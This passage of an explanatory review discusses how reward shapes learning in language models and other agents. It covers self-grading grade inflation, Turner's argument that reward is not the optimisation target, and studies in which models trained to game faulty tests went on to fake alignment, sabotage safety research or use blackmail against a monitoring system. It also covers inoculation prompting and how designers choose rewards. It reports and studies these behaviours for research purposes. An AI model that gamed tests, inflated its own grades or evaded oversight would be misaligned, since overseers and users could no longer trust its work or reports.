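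- *Control*: the model answered, and its reward was its accuracy.
- *Honest*: the model answered and graded its own answer, but its reward was still its accuracy.
- *Selfgrade*: the model answered and graded its own answer, and the grade was its reward.

The prompts in the last two conditions were the same, so any difference between them must come from whether the grade counted.

With Llama on the summary task, reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it was not. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. In the Honest condition, reviews and arithmetic showed little or no inflation.

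The comparison between Honest and Selfgrade is convincing evidence that control of the reward inflates grades, but the headline figure of 0.92 overstates the effect because more than half of that inflation occurred without any incentive. Some of the inflation may also reflect a difference in scale, since a model could reasonably give a decent summary a higher grade than its word overlap with one reference.

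The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. In the Selfgrade condition the reward did not depend on the answer, so nothing in training encouraged better summaries, and the models never had to choose between tampering and a rewarded task. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, which Africa and Ting interpret as a sign that capable models may treat the task and the manipulation as additive sources of reward. But since correct sums were not rewarded in that condition, it is more probable that Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and training did not remove that ability.

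Africa and Ting conclude that separating grades from rewards removes the immediate incentive to inflate grades in models of this size. They warn that more capable models might still do so, for example to influence deployment decisions, and their experiment could not detect this. The experiment also does not test Cohen's argument about how an agent interprets its reward. The training algorithm makes an output more likely when it receives more reward than the recent average, so the model would learn to give high grades more often even if it had no hypothesis about where its reward came from.

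## Reward as a cause of learning rather than a message

Cohen's agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and Everitt and Hutter's chess program revises its beliefs after each reward reading. Most systems that people train do neither when a reward arrives. In 2022 Alex Turner argued that reward changes these systems even though they never read it, which he summarised as "reward is not the optimisation target". A trained system will tend to do what was rewarded in training, but it doesn't necessarily do so for the sake of the reward.

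If Turner is right, a system in training usually infers nothing about its designer's intentions from the reward. The reward only makes some behaviours more common and others rarer. His argument does not affect inverse reward design, because a person who reads a written reward function can still ask why the designer chose it.

### One update, step by step

Anyone can check the claim against the algorithm. Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which researchers commonly use to train language models on tasks with checkable answers. The policy is a neural network whose weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine the probability of each possible action. For a language model, each action is a word or part of a word.

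1. The model makes several attempts at a task, choosing each word at random according to its current probabilities.
2. A program scores the attempts.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average score from each score.
4. For each attempt, the algorithm calculates which small change to the weights would make that attempt more likely, and multiplies the change by the result of step 3. It then applies the average of these changes.

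As a formula, each attempt contributes

α × (reward − average reward) × ∇ log P(attempt),

where α is a step size and ∇ log P(attempt) is the direction in which the weights must move to make the attempt more likely. Attempts that scored above average become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose that one test in a programming task is wrong, so an honest program scores 0 and a program that special-cases the faulty test scores 1. The model games the test in 2 of 10 attempts, so the average score is 0.2. Subtracting this average from each score leaves 0.8 for the gaming attempts and −0.2 for the honest ones. For a weight that sets the log-odds of gaming, the gradient is also 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for a gaming attempt and −0.2 for an honest one. Multiplying the two values gives 0.64 for each gaming attempt and 0.04 for each honest one, an average of 0.16 over the ten attempts. With a step size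 of 1, this update raises the probability of gaming from 0.20 to about 0.23. After enough rounds, the model games the test every time. The average score is then 1, so subtracting it leaves 0 for every attempt, and learning stops even though the reward is at its maximum.

The model never needs to know its score. The score affects it only after the attempt is over, as a multiplier on a change to its weights. Adding 5 to every score would make no difference, because the average would also rise by 5. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a reward expresses how good an outcome is. Turner's main example of the same point is reward shaping.

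### Why a trained system might not seek reward

Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward updates the robot's network while it is processing rubbish, bins and grasping, so the update strengthens its responses to them. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates. It could then press the button itself, but this would appeal only to a robot that already cared about being updated. A robot that cared about clearing rubbish would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

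Turner rejects the usual reply that training must produce a system that seeks reward because it selects for high reward. Training selects just as strongly, Turner argues, for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot works in a blue room, every rewarded action also happens near a blue wall, yet few people would expect it to seek blue walls. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people do not make that their overriding aim. As with wins and points in the boat example, no one can tell from the rewards alone which of several things that occurred together the system has come to pursue.

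Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume very thorough exploration, and a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner compares a reward the algorithm never encounters to a drug on the other side of the world. Someone who never tries the drug does not develop a craving for it, however rewarding it would be.

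Turner never claimed that all possible agents work this way. Idealised agents that maximise reward by definition, like the one in Cohen's argument, would tamper with it. He has withdrawn one of his original arguments, which was that reward is unlikely to become a system's main motive because the system can't have thoughts about reward early in training, when they would need to be strengthened. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't think training produces it by default.

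### The case that training favours it

The best argument on the other side is that broad training favors working out how somebody will check the result. This is useful for nearly all kinds of task, whereas special-casing a test is useful for only one. If training consists of twenty equally common kinds of task, a habit specific to one of them can be strengthened in only 5 percent of the rounds, while the general habit can be strengthened in nearly all of them. Fixed habits also fail on unfamiliar tasks, where a system that models the checker can still score well. Turner accepted in 2022 that broad training might strengthen reasoning about reward in this way, but pointed out that it strengthens doing the tasks just as much.

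*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the general habit as "portable proxy optimization", a tendency to pursue whatever an imperfect evaluator rewards most reliably. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, provide some evidence for it. In their environment, a model can either solve a mathematical problem or alter the program that tests its answer. A model picked up the habit when as little as 1 percent of its training examples showed gaming, and subsequent reinforcement learning increased the gaming and spread it beyond the original kind of task. But a habit can spread between similar tasks even if the model has no notion of reward.

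When METR and others reported widespread gaming by 2025 models, many people asked whether Turner had been wrong. He replied that "reward hacking" refers to two things. One is finding an unintended way to do the task, as when a model hardcodes the answers to a test. The other is seeking reward for its own sake, in which case the model would rather get the reward than do the task if it could have only one. Turner sees almost no cases of the second kind. He cites an earlier Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to gradually lead a Claude model to rewrite its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

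One critic accepted that current models are not pure reward-seekers but thought the trend went against Turner's view. OpenAI's o3 sometimes finds exploits that nobody rewarded in training, as long as they count as solving the task, where "the task" is closer to the score than to what the user wants. Turner's distinction is also hard to apply in borderline cases. One model that was supposed to make a program run faster overwrote the timer to read zero. This is reward tampering if the timer is part of the reward process, but ordinary gaming if the timer is only an input to that process, like Cohen's camera.

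Ordinary gaming is poor evidence for either side, because a model with a habit of special-casing and a model that wants a high score are about equally likely to special-case a faulty test. Newly invented exploits are better evidence, because a habit formed on one exploit does not predict a different one. They suggest that training can produce a general disposition to satisfy whatever does the checking. Turner's rubbish robot has no such disposition, but having one still falls short of wanting reward. A model's written reasoning does not settle whether it wants reward, since it may mention reward as a means to some other goal.

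### What else a model learns from gaming

Motives are hard to observe, but researchers can measure what else changes in a model that has earned reward by gaming. In the best-known study, from November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about possible exploits and trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to game the tests. It then also faked agreement with its trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research, although nobody had rewarded it for these behaviours. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that develops from narrow training.

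*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary safety training afterwards removed the misbehaviour from tests that resembled chat, but left up to 70 percent of it on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

The School of Reward Hacks, a dataset by Taylor and colleagues (2025), produces a similar effect with demonstrations of gaming on harmless, low-stakes tasks. Models trained to imitate them also gamed new tasks and, in some cases, misbehaved more broadly. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced the broad misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and found none after training on similar examples without the gaming. Both studies used supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers and receives no reward. The mathematics is nearly the same as in training with reward, because the update for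 each answer is the one in step 4 with the multiplier fixed at 1. The studies therefore test what happens when training strengthens gaming, whatever the cause.

Attempts to replicate Anthropic's finding with open models have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute studied Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. According to the post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, these models gamed consistently, but misalignment appeared only in some models and some runs. The post's own results showed gaming without any egregious misalignment.

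Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, did reproduce the effect. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and put hints about the exploits in the prompt. Their misalignment score averages ten measures. In one, the model can use blackmail to prevent the installation of a monitoring system, and in another it can frame a colleague to expand its own role. Runs that learned to game scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than runs that did not. The result therefore isn't limited to Anthropic's models, but it depends heavily on the model and the set-up.

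### The same reward under a different prompt

The obvious remedy is to remove the exploits, but this takes a lot of work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes merged across 114 repositories of training environments during a single training run. One public environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another contained the correct solution in the project's version history.

*Inoculation prompting* changes the instructions without changing the reward or removing the exploits. Developers train the model with a prompt that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, then remove the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model trained this way still gamed but showed much less misalignment in tests without the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues put the reduction at 75 to 90 percent and report that Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training its Claude models.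 In Jose and Stastny's replication, one prompt included "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The inoculated models learned to game, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to. Golechha and colleagues, however, found no measurable benefit. The prompt that asked for gaming gave the highest average misalignment, though a co-author agreed in a discussion that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much.

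The reward and the gaming were the same with and without the permission, yet the models learned different things, as one would expect if a model interpreted its reward in context. Similarly, a student who finds and uses the answer key during an exam is cheating, unless the teacher asked the student to look for leaked answers.

Supervised experiments show the effect under tighter control. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on programs that hardcoded the answer to a visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the model gamed less afterwards and wrote correct programs more often. With two of the four prompts they tried, it did better than before training, even though every training example was a hack. Four instructions unrelated to gaming worked much less well, so making the training prompt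 differ from the test prompt is not enough.

In a simpler demonstration, Tan and colleagues rewrote answers to mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learned both habits. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still in capitals.

They suggest that the prompt makes the inoculated trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. The update rule shows why. In supervised training, the push on a weight that sets the log-odds of Spanish is 1 − p, where p is the probability of Spanish given the prompt. If the prompt raises p from 0.01 to 0.95, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05. In reinforcement learning, the prompt also reduces how far the weight has to move. Raising the probability of gaming from 0.20 to 0.99 requires the log-odds to rise by about 6.0, but only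 by about 1.7 if a prompt that permits gaming raises the starting probability to 0.95.

This account predicts that the prompts that best elicit a behaviour should also inoculate against it best. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two effects in four cases. In a fifth case, which used the Qwen model, no prompt elicited gaming before training, yet inoculation worked, so a smaller push cannot be the only mechanism. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) similarly reports that inoculation prompts often fail to elicit the traits they are meant to suppress.

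Alex Mallen, one of Wichers's co-authors, has pointed out that their prompts had to describe the expected misbehaviour quite specifically, while Anthropic's general permissions worked well in reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes the training answers itself while the prompt is present, so even a vague permission has already made the exploits in those answers more likely.

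### Honest answers, more gaming

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes an experiment by Ariana Azarbal in which gaming increased even though every training example ended in an honest answer. Azarbal gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each came with one incorrect test. A prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and it did so in 28 percent of its answers. She let the model attempt each problem up to ten times, kept only honest solutions and checked them by hand. She then trained the model on the remaining 146 solutions without that prompt.

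On new problems of the same kind, the model gamed significantly more than before. A model trained on the same honest answers with the prompt left in gamed less. The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and noted that a test was wrong in 20 percent. In one, it considered a workaround for the incorrect tests and then wrote the correct function anyway. Training made the model more likely to produce everything in the passage, including the thought of a workaround.

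This is hard to explain if approval works as a message to the model. All 146 of the solutions the trainers approved were honest, so anyone reading approval as a message would have concluded that the trainers wanted honesty. The trainers also approved the reasoning, but no competent reader would take that to outweigh the honesty of every approved solution.

Turner, who had suggested that perfect labels might still go wrong, counts the result as a success for his older view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. One reader of the post distinguished that view, which is about computations inside the network, from the experiment's finding that training makes written reasoning more likely when it precedes an approved answer. An update changes the weights in whatever way most easily makes the same words more likely, and that could involve different computations from the ones that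 originally produced them. The finding about written reasoning is well supported, but the claim about internal computations is plausible and untested here.

The result has other limits. Azarbal had not trained on the answers without the reasoning, though she agreed that doing so would be valuable. The same examples also reduced gaming in GPT-4.1, which gamed often before the training, but the reduction was larger when the prompt was left in. According to the post, this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models game today.

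Azarbal and colleagues later reversed the procedure and called their method *recontextualisation*. They collected answers under prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained the model on those answers as if they had come from prompts that permitted it. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the model learned to resist misbehaving even when its instructions allowed it.

### Interpretation or association

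There are two ways to explain why a permission changes what a model learns. In the first, the model makes something like an inference. To use invented numbers, a dishonest assistant might game a faulty test 90 percent of the time and an honest one 5 percent, so gaming is 18 times as likely from the dishonest assistant. If the instructions ask for gaming, both do it 90 percent of the time, so gaming is no longer evidence of dishonesty. Tan and colleagues use similar language when they suggest that an inoculation prompt works by "explaining away" an apparent bad intention. Even on this account, the inference is about what kind of assistant the model is, and only indirectly about what the designer wants.

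The second explanation does not require the model to infer anything. Models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with deceit and malice. An update that makes gaming more likely strengthens the features of the network that produced it, and when the instructions don't permit gaming, these include features that also produce other kinds of bad behaviour. When the instructions do permit it, the features involved in following instructions contribute more to the gaming, so the update strengthens them more. In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the Wichers team writes that the original theory was about matching the instructions to the rewarded behaviour. The commenter now thinks the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training does not strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

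Much of the evidence could come either from a model that understands the prompt or from a prompt that has to activate the right associations. Experiments by Tan and colleagues produced two such results. A placebo prompt with nearly the same wording as a successful one had no effect, so what the prompt describes matters. Another prompt, which relied on a made-up fact, worked only after they had taught the model that fact.

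Other results favour association as the explanation. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" doesn't give permission to game anything, yet it greatly reduced the misalignment caused by the School of Reward Hacks dataset. It even worked for a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music, which also causes some misalignment. Inoculation adapters use no words at all. Each is a small set of extra weights that carries the unwanted trait during training and is removed afterwards. In many situations adapters appear to work better than prompts, though they convey nothing about what the trainers want.

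Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models misbehave again when a prompt merely resembles the one used in training. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without such a prompt, the inoculated models almost never said they were Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31 percent of the time. With the training prompt, the inoculated models nearly always said it, and they often did so even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". If they had understood the training prompt as permission, they would not have treated a prohibition as permission too.

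These were supervised experiments on answers that the model had not written, and the problem shrinks in conditions closer to Anthropic's. In another test, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. Repeating the inoculation prompt afterwards produced misaligned replies 21.6 percent of the time if another model had written the false answers, but 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them. In the second case, prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning had no effect. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the inoculation prompt was 3.1 percent with the reasoning and 6.3 percent with it removed. An inferential account would predict this, because the reasoning often gives an innocent explanation for the false answer. But the explanation could also just be another context that the model associates with the behaviour.

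Some of the benefit may have nothing to do with what the prompt says. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that any fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can tie what a model learns to that prompt, so that the behaviour doesn't appear without it. They could not determine how much of the benefit this explains, and the amount seems to vary with the set-up. It can't explain all of it, because the placebo prompt failed and the models that Tan and colleagues inoculated against broad misalignment still showed the narrow behaviour without the prompt.

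Jose and Stastny came closest to directly testing whether a model interprets rewards in light of its beliefs. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented gaming as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then described gaming favorably, defended it when challenged and approved of its own hacks. If it interpreted rewards in light of its beliefs, this belief should have worked like an inoculation prompt. But after reinforcement learning, the models trained on these documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on misalignment, higher than every run without the documents.

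This is the best single piece of evidence against interpretation, but Jose and Stastny conclude that the implanted belief may be shallow. A model that only talks as if gaming were acceptable has no such belief to interpret anything with. In a second experiment, documents that linked gaming to a consequentialist style of ethics did make models more consequentialist after they learned to game. Training on documents can therefore create a new association that affects later learning, but at this scale the new association may be too weak to override the old one between gaming and bad character.

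### An experiment to separate them

The order of events can distinguish reward as a message from reward as a cause of learning. Someone who draws a conclusion from evidence should revise it if they learn that the circumstances were different, and Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whichever fact they learn first. When reward changes a network's weights, the update has already happened by the time an explanation arrives.

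Researchers could give all the faulty programming tasks a made-up project name, such as Heron, and train three groups of models with the same rewards until they all game the tests almost every time. They would give the first group documents before this training explaining that Heron's managers plant faulty tests and want models to exploit them. They would give the second group the same documents after the training, and the third group documents after the training about a different project that never came up in it. The researchers would then test all three groups for misbehaviour on unrelated tasks that never mention Heron.

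If the models had inferred from their rewards that they were cheats, the documents should prevent that conclusion in the first group and undo it in the second, so both groups should behave better than the third. If the rewards only strengthened gaming and whatever goes with it, the documents would come too late for the second group, which should behave like the third. The first group alone could not settle the question, because reading the documents beforehand might make gaming more likely from the start and so leave less for training to change.

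The models would have to use the documents, for instance by predicting correctly whether Heron's managers would welcome an exploit that the documents do not describe. Jose and Stastny found that a model can pass such tests and still learn as if it had never read the documents. A failure in the second group would therefore be weaker evidence than a success, which would be hard to explain without some form of inference.

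## Whether designers choose rewards as the inference assumes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to choose a reward for the behaviour it leads to in the training environment. Other researchers have since watched people choose rewards or asked them how they did it. The assumption fits some of these people, but many chose their numbers for other reasons, and a reader who doesn't know those reasons can easily infer the wrong intention.

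### Rewards that differ from the aim on purpose

Competent designers sometimes write a reward that they know differs from the intended objective. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) mentions several motives: making a complicated task easier to learn, dividing it into parts, testing whether a system can learn in a more complex environment, and theoretical interest.

Hungry Thirsty, a grid game that Satinder Singh and his colleagues used in 2009, shows how large the difference can be. Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. Success is the number of steps without hunger, so thirst matters only because it prevents eating.

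The reward design problem, as Singh's group posed it, does not require the reward to resemble the designer's own measure of success. The group searched exhaustively through possible rewards for the game Hungry Thirsty, and *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports the best one from that search. The last column of the table shows a reward that an expert wrote for Booth's study of the game.

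| State of the agent | Success | Best reward in Singh's search | One expert's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Singh's search kept its reward values because a learning agent ate more with them. A fed agent earns 1 when thirsty and 0.5 when not, so someone who took the values literally would wrongly conclude that the designers preferred it to be thirsty. The small difference between −0.05 and −0.01 rewards drinking, which is a useful step towards eating.

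The expert's reward also encourages drinking, but much more strongly. A literal reader would conclude that the expert prefers a hungry agent beside the water to a fed but thirsty one, although the real aim implies the opposite preference. An agent that maximised this reward would make the same mistake, because the best policy under it is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

Potential shaping can give such hints without changing the best policy, as Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. In Hungry Thirsty, it could add 0.3 to the reward when the agent quenches its thirst and subtract 0.3 when the thirst returns. Ignoring discounting, these changes can never total more than 0.3, however long the agent stays at the water. The expert's reward gives 0.3 for every step there without thirst, or up to 60 over a game of 200 steps. A reader who recognises potential shaping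 can ignore it, but this is difficult if the designer has written down only the total reward.

Inverse reward design interprets a reward by the behavior it would produce rather than by its literal values, so it works well on the reward from Singh's search. The agent would eat a lot under that reward, and the method infers that the designer wanted it to eat. Under the expert's reward, the agent would only drink, so the same procedure counts that reward as evidence that the expert wanted drinking.

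### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

Booth and colleagues gave the game to 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, at four American universities. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and to train the best agent they could. They talked aloud as they worked. All of them knew how success would be measured, so the researchers could compare each reward with a known intention.

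Twenty-nine of the 30 designers added rewards beyond the measure of success, although every available algorithm could learn without them. An extra reward is therefore almost no evidence of an extra aim. Even if every designer who cared about something besides hunger added extra rewards, the likelihood ratio in favour of a second aim would be only 1/0.97, or about 1.03. A particular term, or an unusually large one, might be stronger evidence.

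Of the 30 rewards, 25 had the right best policy when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design. That seems fair, because many participants may never have watched an agent in the hardest layout. The game moved the food and water each time a participant trained a new agent, and participants tried about four different rewards on average.

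The participants' comments as they worked fit the assumption less well. Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent chose numbers by judging how good each state was on its own. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time, though the agent's behaviour depends on the accumulated reward. The expert in the table reasoned that being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger. This makes some sense as a judgment of the agent's prospects, since an agent that isn't thirsty can go and eat, but it confuses means with ends, the same mistake that kept the farm robot ploughing. Another participant noticed that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state.

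At least at first, these designers were rating states rather than choosing a reward for the behaviour it would lead to. A reader who knew this could treat the numbers as a rough ranking of states and ignore what a maximiser would do with them.

A reader who does work out the behaviour also needs to know which learner the designer used. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 rewards for the game with different settings of a standard algorithm. One reward gave 0.1 for being fed and not thirsty and −1 for everything else. Agents given this reward spent roughly 87,000 to 102,000 of their 400,000 training steps without hunger when the discount rate was 0.8, but about 5,000 to 20,000 when it was 0.99. An observer who wrongly assumed the higher rate would predict an agent that hardly ate, and might infer that the designer did not care whether it ate.

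Across all 5,196 rewards, the rankings at the two discount rates were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. The scores cover the whole of training, so they partly measure how fast an agent learns, and rankings based on final behaviour might agree better. But designers tune their rewards during training, so speed of learning influences which reward they keep. Inverse reward design assumes that the agent model is known, which is often not the case for a published reward.

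### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

An hour-long grid game is weak evidence of how designers choose rewards in a research project. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined rewards from 19 published papers on training cars to drive themselves, ten of them in detail. They compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. They could make this comparison for nine of the rewards, and seven gave a higher total to the trip that ended in a crash.

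A designer can easily write such a reward by accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complete trip earns 20 for progress and a crash subtracts 5. A car that crashes halfway gets 10 − 5 = 5, and a parked car gets 0. Raising the penalty to 30 lowers the crash score to −20, which is worse than parking. But driving still scores higher on average than parking if the car completes more than half of its trips, because each completed trip earns 20 and each crash loses 20. For parking to score higher whenever the car crashes more than once in 10,000 trips, the penalty would have to be about 200,000.

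Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the real rewards. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The most cautious reward would have approved of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where the comparison is unfair.)

The engineers probably set the crash penalties in these rewards to suit the learner, even though most of the rewards, read literally, imply that they would rather wreck a car than leave it in the garage. Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that a car given a heavy penalty may correctly learn that it drives too badly to be on the road, and so never move or improve. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. A simulated crash hurts nobody, so a designer who wants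 the car to learn has little reason to make the penalty match how bad a real crash would be. The size of the penalty is therefore mostly evidence about the training algorithm.

These teams' methods match inverse reward design better than their numbers do. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned driving satisfied them. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. People who work this way choose rewards by the behaviour they produce in training, even if they begin by rating states. As with the warehouse of mock homes, the finished reward is evidence of what the designers wanted from the driving they saw, but not of whether they wanted a car to set out at all.

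Shaping makes these rewards harder to interpret. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded results and also ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, not changing lanes or steering straight. They studied eight of those 13 in detail, and none of the eight stated which part of the reward was a hint and which was the aim. Knox and colleagues recommend writing the two separately. This would help anyone who later tried to infer the designer's intention at least as much as it would help the designer.

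Their test of crashing against parking checks whether the reward ranks two outcomes as people do, so it needs no theory of how designers choose rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a measure of how closely a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of behaviours. The paper warns that the measure can mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes.

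### Rewards as verdicts on single steps

Like the experts, people outside engineering commonly rate states one at a time. Mark Ho and his co-authors tested whether people who give rewards are setting up incentives or sending messages. In their example, an owner wants her dog to follow a garden path to the house and gives it a biscuit for each step in the right direction. A dog that takes each biscuit as a sign that the step was correct learns the route, but one that only wants biscuits does better to walk back and forth. If a step forward earns 1 and a step back loses 0.5, the dog gains 0.5 for every two steps and can keep pacing indefinitely.

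In *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people recruited online to train virtual dogs in a garden of nine tiles. In each of 24 trials, participants watched a different dog take a single step and responded on a scale from an electric shock to a few treats. They also judged which mixtures of rewards and punishments a dog would find worthwhile. Of the 39 participants whose answers counted, 36 created at least one loop that a treat-seeking dog could exploit, even by their own judgment of what a dog would find worthwhile.

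In the next experiments, participants trained one dog over several days. When it walked in a loop after two days of perfect performance, they still gave the loop a positive total reward, 0.67 on average. In a second group, who had watched seven perfect days, the total was 0.19, close enough to zero to be chance. This group still rewarded correct steps, but less. Ho and colleagues take the slow decline as further evidence of communication, since someone managing incentives would have quickly removed the loop's net reward. In a third set of experiments, people trained learners that did maximise reward, and Ho and colleagues report the same strong bias towards communication in all three sets.

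For a reader who wants to recover the teacher's intention, everything depends on the observation model. Inverse reward design asks what a reward maximiser would do. When Ho and colleagues computed this for a learner that cares about the distant future, the answer was a loop for 38 of the 39 participants, so the inference would conclude that nearly all of them wanted a dog that paces. Their alternative treats each response as a verdict on one step:

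P(target | feedback) ∝ P(target) × Π P(response to step *i* | target).

Here the target is the route the teacher has in mind, and Π multiplies the probabilities for all the steps. A teacher with the path in mind would probably reward steps along it and punish steps into the flower beds, so this model identifies the path as the target.

Even this model does not fit everyone. The answers fell into two large groups of similar size. One group rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the model predicts. The other rewarded any step onto the path, including steps away from the house. This second group's feedback alone would show that the dog should keep off the flowers, but not where it should go.

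These participants were members of the public reacting to cartoon dogs, whereas an engineer who writes a reward function and then sees the result has a chance to notice the loop. But the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study made much the same mistake, even though they were working with an optimisation algorithm.

### Rewards written by language models

In recent work, a language model often writes the rewards instead of a person. The model reads a description of the task, and often the source code of the simulated environment, and proposes several rewards as short programs. The system trains a policy with each one, scores the policies, and asks the model to improve the most successful reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such systems, describes one run in which a model wrote eight rewards for a robot that had to press a button. The best reward led to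 success in 89 percent of attempts and the worst in none.

Such a system comes closer to the assumption of inverse reward design than any of the people above, because it chooses rewards for the behaviour they lead to in training. In the common version, though, it judges that behaviour by a benchmark's score, so the reward is good evidence of what the benchmark measures. The person's intention affects the reward only through the task description, the environment and the score.

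Two of the researchers watched videos of the resulting policies and rated whether each robot had done the task and whether it had done it naturally. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 learned policies reached at least 75 percent of the score available from the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Robots that were supposed to walk or crawl flailed instead. The researchers then wrote two simple programs, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place, and both scored about as well. The fault therefore lay mainly in the benchmark's human-designed reward, and the automated search exposed it.

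There were only two raters, and both were also authors with a stake in the results. They agreed well about whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less well about naturalness (0.54). Still, a humanoid that hops backwards is clearly not walking. The paper suggests that stronger models will probably widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback, because a description usually states the goal but says little about how to achieve it.

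### Asking for more than one reward

A single reward is consistent with many intentions, and a designer can narrow them down by providing more rewards. In the simplified boat race, the reward for one course could not show whether the designer wanted wins or points. Suppose the designer also writes a reward for a second course, where the boat can either finish for 1 win or hit a target for 1 point, and this reward leads the boat to finish. With β = 2, the probability of choosing such a reward is 0.88 for a designer who wants wins, 0.12 for one who wants points, and 0.5 for one who values both equally.

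| Intention | After one course | After two courses |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Points | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Both equally | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Losing | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Ellis Ratner and his co-authors tested this approach with people in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Thirty participants adjusted sliders to set rewards for a grid world, and 60 did so for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Each participant used both methods, writing a single reward for all the training environments and a separate reward for each one. Averaged over the two tasks, separate rewards took 51 percent less time and led to 70 percent less regret in new environments.

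The comparison also included a version in which the robot treated the single reward as an observation, as in inverse reward design. In the grid world, this reduced regret compared with following the reward literally. There is little other evidence that the inference helps with rewards written by real people. Separate rewards reduced regret further. However, the researchers showed participants the desired route and asked for a reward that would produce it. Participants therefore did not have to decide what they wanted, and the task made them choose rewards by the behaviour they would produce. The study shows that the inference works when designers choose rewards this way, but not how often they do.

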